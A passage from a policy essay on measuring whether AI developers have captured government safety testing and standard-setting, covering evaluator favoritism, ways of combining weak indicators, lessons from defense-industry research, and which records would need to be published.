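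The most direct evidence of favoritism would come from comparing how evaluators treated their future employers with how they treated everyone else. Their overall strictness isn't enough, because the patent examiners who favored future employers did good work on average. The calculation needs two comparisons:

unexplained leniency = (colleagues' findings on the future employer − colleagues' findings on others) − (the evaluator's findings on the future employer − the evaluator's findings on others)

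Suppose an evaluator who later joins Developer A recorded an average of six serious problems in each of A's models and ten in each model from other companies. Colleagues recorded an average of eight in A's models and ten in the others. The colleagues' difference of two suggests that A's models are somewhat safer, but the evaluator's difference was four, which leaves two problems per model unexplained.

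That remainder could still have an innocent explanation, such as the evaluator getting A's simpler models. Assigning models to evaluators by lottery would rule out this explanation, as the near-random assignment of applications did for patents. The colleagues are also an imperfect baseline, because they may be going easy on A if they hope to work there too. In that case, the calculation will understate the favoritism.

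Favoritism would also be hard to detect because evaluators make so few decisions. Suppose they normally pass two-thirds of the models they test, and favoritism raises the pass rate by 8.5 percentage points, the lowest estimate for patent examiners. An 80 percent chance of detecting this would require roughly 440 decisions about companies that later hired the evaluators and 440 about other companies. An office that tests a handful of developers' models won't make that many decisions for a long time. It could have a second team rescore a sample of old tests without knowing which company made each model. This might reveal a large bias in a particular test, even if it couldn't measure a small average bias.

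Results for people who came from industry may be no clearer. Emery and Faccio cite two studies of the Federal Communications Commission. One linked moves from broadcasting to the commission with decisions that favored broadcasters, while the other found that commissioners' industry backgrounds did little to explain their votes.

### Combining weak signals

Since every indicator is weak alone, it is tempting to add them up. The logic is simple if the indicators are independent:

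new odds of capture = old odds × (chance of the result with capture ÷ chance of the result without it)

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that developers have captured a standard, or odds of 1 to 4. A result that is twice as likely with capture as without it raises the odds to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. Three such independent results together would raise the odds from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

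Indicators of capture often won't be independent. A strict new safety law would give developers reason to hire more officials, as companies in other industries do when rules tighten, and to lobby more and submit longer comments. All three numbers would rise for the same innocent reason, so treating them as separate evidence of capture would count that reason three times. Indicators from different stages of the standard-setting process are more informative together. If developers asked for a test to be dropped, officials dropped it without a technical reason, and the official responsible was already in job talks with one of those developers, no single innocent cause would easily explain the whole sequence.

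The seven indicators can help show that companies acted and that policy changed, but none measures the public interest, so someone still has to argue that the original rule was better. Where testing is voluntary and no statute sets a benchmark, the office could write down what each test is for and what evidence would justify dropping it before it hears from developers.

### What carries over from defense

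The share of departing officials who join industry is the easiest defense measurement to apply to AI. GAO has already shown how to count departing officials and match them to employers' pay records. The main change is to track moves to investment firms, auditors and contractors as well as to AI developers. The time between jobs also applies to AI, if offices record when job talks began.

Total lobbying spending is at least a rough guide to how hard defense contractors are pushing for a larger Pentagon budget, because most of them want one. For AI developers, researchers would first have to sort the spending by the policy position it supports.

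The other four indicators are the closest to the content of safety rules, but they have no real precedent in the defense studies, which measured contracts, prices and share values. Research on public comments offers a starting point for measuring overlap with final rules. Research on credit ratings offers one for evaluators' income, and research on patents, insurance and credit ratings offers one for strictness. Measuring the influence of committee seats on AI standards would need a new method.

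### Records that would have to be published first

Most of these measurements are impossible today because the records are private, scattered or don't exist. The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Even for ordinary public comments on AI, Tran and colleagues had to file freedom of information requests to get 146 that agencies had not posted. At a minimum, outsiders would need:

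- each model version that an office tested, the problems it found, and what the developer changed before release
- every draft of a standard, with the submissions and meeting notes that came before it
- the number of staff in each office, and where each leaver went
- the dates on which officials began job talks with developers, and their last decisions about those companies
- the employers and funders of everyone on a standards committee
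- each evaluator's income from its largest client and from all developers, with any free computing or access
- lobbying filings that give the amount spent on AI safety and the position taken.

Researchers should collect test results and drafts first because these are the hardest to reconstruct. They can often find out years later where someone went to work, but they may never recover a deleted draft or learn what was said in an unrecorded meeting.

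Some details should stay confidential. A full report on a model's ability to help with nerve agents could help someone make them, and a table of departures from a small office could identify people who have done nothing wrong. The office could publish the number and severity of problems found in each model, and give the full reports and evaluators' names to an auditor bound by secrecy, much as GAO handled tax records.

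Carpenter suggests an executive order that sets out criteria for measuring capture, and discusses who might apply them. Inspectors general have the right investigative powers but may be too busy, and universities depend increasingly on government and corporate money. Another drawback of an executive order is that the White House would write the criteria for the center, whose staff already report to it informally. GAO answers to Congress and has experience with this kind of audit, but Congress would have to request one every year or two to keep pace with new models, which is far more often than it has for the Pentagon.
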